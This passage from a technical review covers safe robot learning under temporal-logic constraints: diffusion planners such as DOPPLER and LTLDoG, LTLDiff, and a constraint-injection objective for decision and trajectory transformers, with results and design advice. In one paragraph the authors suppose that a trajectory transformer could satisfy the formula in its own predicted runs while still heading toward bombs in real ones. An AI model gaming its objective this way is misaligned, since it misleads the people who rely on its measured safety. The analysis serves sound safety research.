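The diffusion model might propose many nearly identical options, so DOPPLER pushes them apart by raising the determinant of a matrix of their similarities. For two options with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which rises from 0.02 at c = 0.99 to 0.75 at c = 0.5.

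On the block-pushing task with unseen formulae, DOPPLER had a satisfaction rate of 94%, compared with 63% for LTLDoG-R and 39% for LTLDoG-S. Feng and colleagues also tested DOPPLER and LTLDoG on a robot dog, with 80 runs each. In some runs, a person picked the robot up and put it down elsewhere.

| Room | Disturbance | LTLDoG | DOPPLER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 70% | 95% |
| Laboratory | Dog moved by hand | 45% | 95% |
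| Office | None | 30% | 95% |
| Office | Dog moved by hand | 15% | 85% |

LTLDoG succeeded much less often in the new trials than in its own paper, especially in the office, where it had previously succeeded in 23 of 24 runs. The examples shown from the new trials are harder, with two reach-avoid stages each. DOPPLER failed mostly in places unlike those in the recordings, where the diffusion model could not generate usable options. Feng and colleagues call this DOPPLER's main limitation, because a task may need a movement that no recording contains.

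### Adding the formula to sequence models and demonstrations

Transformers can also learn from recorded runs by treating them as sequences. A decision transformer predicts the actions that would lead to a desired total reward. A trajectory transformer predicts states and rewards as well as actions. In 2024, Zijian Guo and colleagues introduced a decision transformer that takes a temporal logic specification as input.

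Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead add the formula to the training objective. The network generates sample runs, and a differentiable version of the automaton estimates the probability P that they satisfy the formula. Training then minimises

α(−log P) + (1 − α)L,

where L is the usual error in predicting the recorded data and α sets the weight of the formula.

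They tested this in a grid with bombs and goals, with three training runs per setting. The decision transformer hit a bomb in every test episode without the formula and at every α up to 0.4. At α = 0.6 it avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and at α = 0.8 it always reached a goal safely. For the trajectory transformer, α = 0.8 reduced the share of episodes that ended at a bomb only from 65% to 47%. When the formula also required reaching a goal, the best setting raised satisfaction from 1.8% to 4.7%, and the bomb rate stayed at 65%.

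Ansarifard and colleagues leave the difference between the two networks to future work. One possible reason for the difference is that a trajectory transformer can raise P without acting more safely. If it learned to predict that a step towards a bomb leads somewhere harmless, its sample runs would satisfy the formula even though its real runs would not.

LTLDiff, by Meng and Yin, applies guided diffusion to teams of one to four robot arms. A language model writes the LTLf formula for each task from a description in words. The formula then influences how the motion planner produces demonstrations, how the diffusion policy is trained, and how movements are generated at test time.

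Meng and Yin tested LTLDiff on 11 simulated tasks. With 150 demonstrations per task, average success rose from 47% with an ordinary diffusion policy to 61% with LTLDiff for one arm, from 28% to 47% for two, from 21% to 37% for three and from 10% to 12% for four. LTLDiff did worse on some tasks, such as stacking one cube on another, where success fell from 44% to 21%. Neither method ever completed the longest task. For one arm, using the formula only to produce demonstrations left average success at 47%, while using it only in the policy raised success to 56%. Meng and Yin report success rates but no violation rates, so their results do not show whether the arms became safer.

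The formulae that language models write also need checking. For picking up a piece of meat, LTLDiff's formula includes G(p₁ → X F p₂), where p₁ means "meat grasped" and p₂ means "meat lifted". By the usual definition, X is false at the last step of a finite trace, so if p₁ stays true while the gripper holds the meat, a run that ends with the meat held at the right height violates the formula. For LTLDoG, Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ten formulae and used the first four. They found that three of the others did not match their own descriptions, including one that was described as visiting at least three regions but required only one.

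### Successful recordings can hide the risk

A method that imitates only successful runs can choose a dangerous route because it ignores how often the same actions failed. Suppose the recordings contain equal numbers of trips by the short and long routes, with h = 0.1. LTLDoG aims to generate paths in proportion to how often they occur among the recordings that satisfy the formula. Short trips make up

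0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5) = 47%

of these. The robot would take the short route on 47% of its trips and fall on 4.7%, compared with 5% if it simply imitated all the recordings. If 90% of the recorded trips took the short route, guidance would reduce the rate of falls only from 9% to 8.9%.

DOPPLER could do worse in this building because its options include the positions reached. "Take the short route and arrive at the shelf" and "take the short route and fall" are therefore different options with different values. Whatever the value of h, the program prefers the first option to the long route because it earns the reward sooner. But the robot can choose only its actions, so it falls on one trip in ten, and choosing again after each option cannot undo a fall.

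This problem was probably minor in the mazes and rooms, where the main question was whether the robot could follow a plan. It matters when the same action can succeed or fail by chance. A learner can avoid it by averaging over all recorded outcomes of an action, as ordinary Q-learning does, but only if the recordings include the failures.

### Whether offline learning is safer

Training on recorded data adds no violations, since the robot does not move. But if an exploring robot collected the data, it had accidents while doing so. Later robots can learn from the recordings without repeating those accidents, so reusing the data avoids more accidents as more policies learn from it. A careful human driver might collect data without accidents, but would probably avoid the stairwell, and the recordings would then contain no information about the short route.

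Rare dangers can be missing even from a large dataset. The probability that 100 recorded crossings contain no fall is 37% if h = 0.01 and 90% if h = 0.001. People who prepare data may also delete failed runs to keep only good demonstrations, and the remaining recordings then look the same as those from a building with h = 0.

The first deployment is then the policy's first test in the real building. If the policy takes the short route, the robot is as likely to fall as one that is still exploring. Choosing the settings can also require several deployments. Ansarifard and colleagues' decision transformer hit bombs at six of the eight values of α they tried, counting zero. A team testing these values one by one in a real building would have had accidents at each of the six before finding one that worked.

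Offline learning also loses the guarantees of the online methods. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and ACQL require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. The PAC algorithms choose which actions to sample until they have enough data, but a fixed dataset may never contain those actions. LTLDoG, DOPPLER, LTLDiff and the constraint injection method have no proof that the policy approaches the highest satisfaction probability, and no bound on its violations. Shields keep their guarantee, because it depends on the shield's model of the danger and not on how the robot learned. A designer can add a shield to an offline policy before the robot first uses it in the real world, though the shield may block movements that the policy relies on.

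### Choosing between simulation, recordings and live training

A designer should start with a simulator if people already know the building's dangers and can estimate each risk well enough to get the right policy. For the delivery robot, this means knowing that it can slip at the stairwell and whether h is above or below about 0.03. The designer can check the simulator by replaying recorded movements in it and comparing the results with the recordings. Simulated trials are harmless, so the simulator is also the best place to train one policy for many formulae and to try different settings.

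Recorded data is the next choice if the surroundings are too complicated to simulate but robots or people have already worked there. The recordings need to cover the movements the task requires and include failures as well as successes. If nobody has recorded the short route, the designer should forbid it rather than rely on the network's estimate. Recordings can also improve a simulator, for example by showing how often a robot slips.

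Live training makes sense when the robot has to learn something that neither the recordings nor the simulation contains, such as how a new floor affects its wheels. It is justified only if the designer knows enough about the danger to build a shield and the owner can accept the violations that the shield may still let through. The robot should start from the best policy that simulation or recordings can provide, so that it needs fewer live trials. If nobody knows enough to build the shield, the robot should not explore near the stairwell until somebody has put a barrier or a net there.
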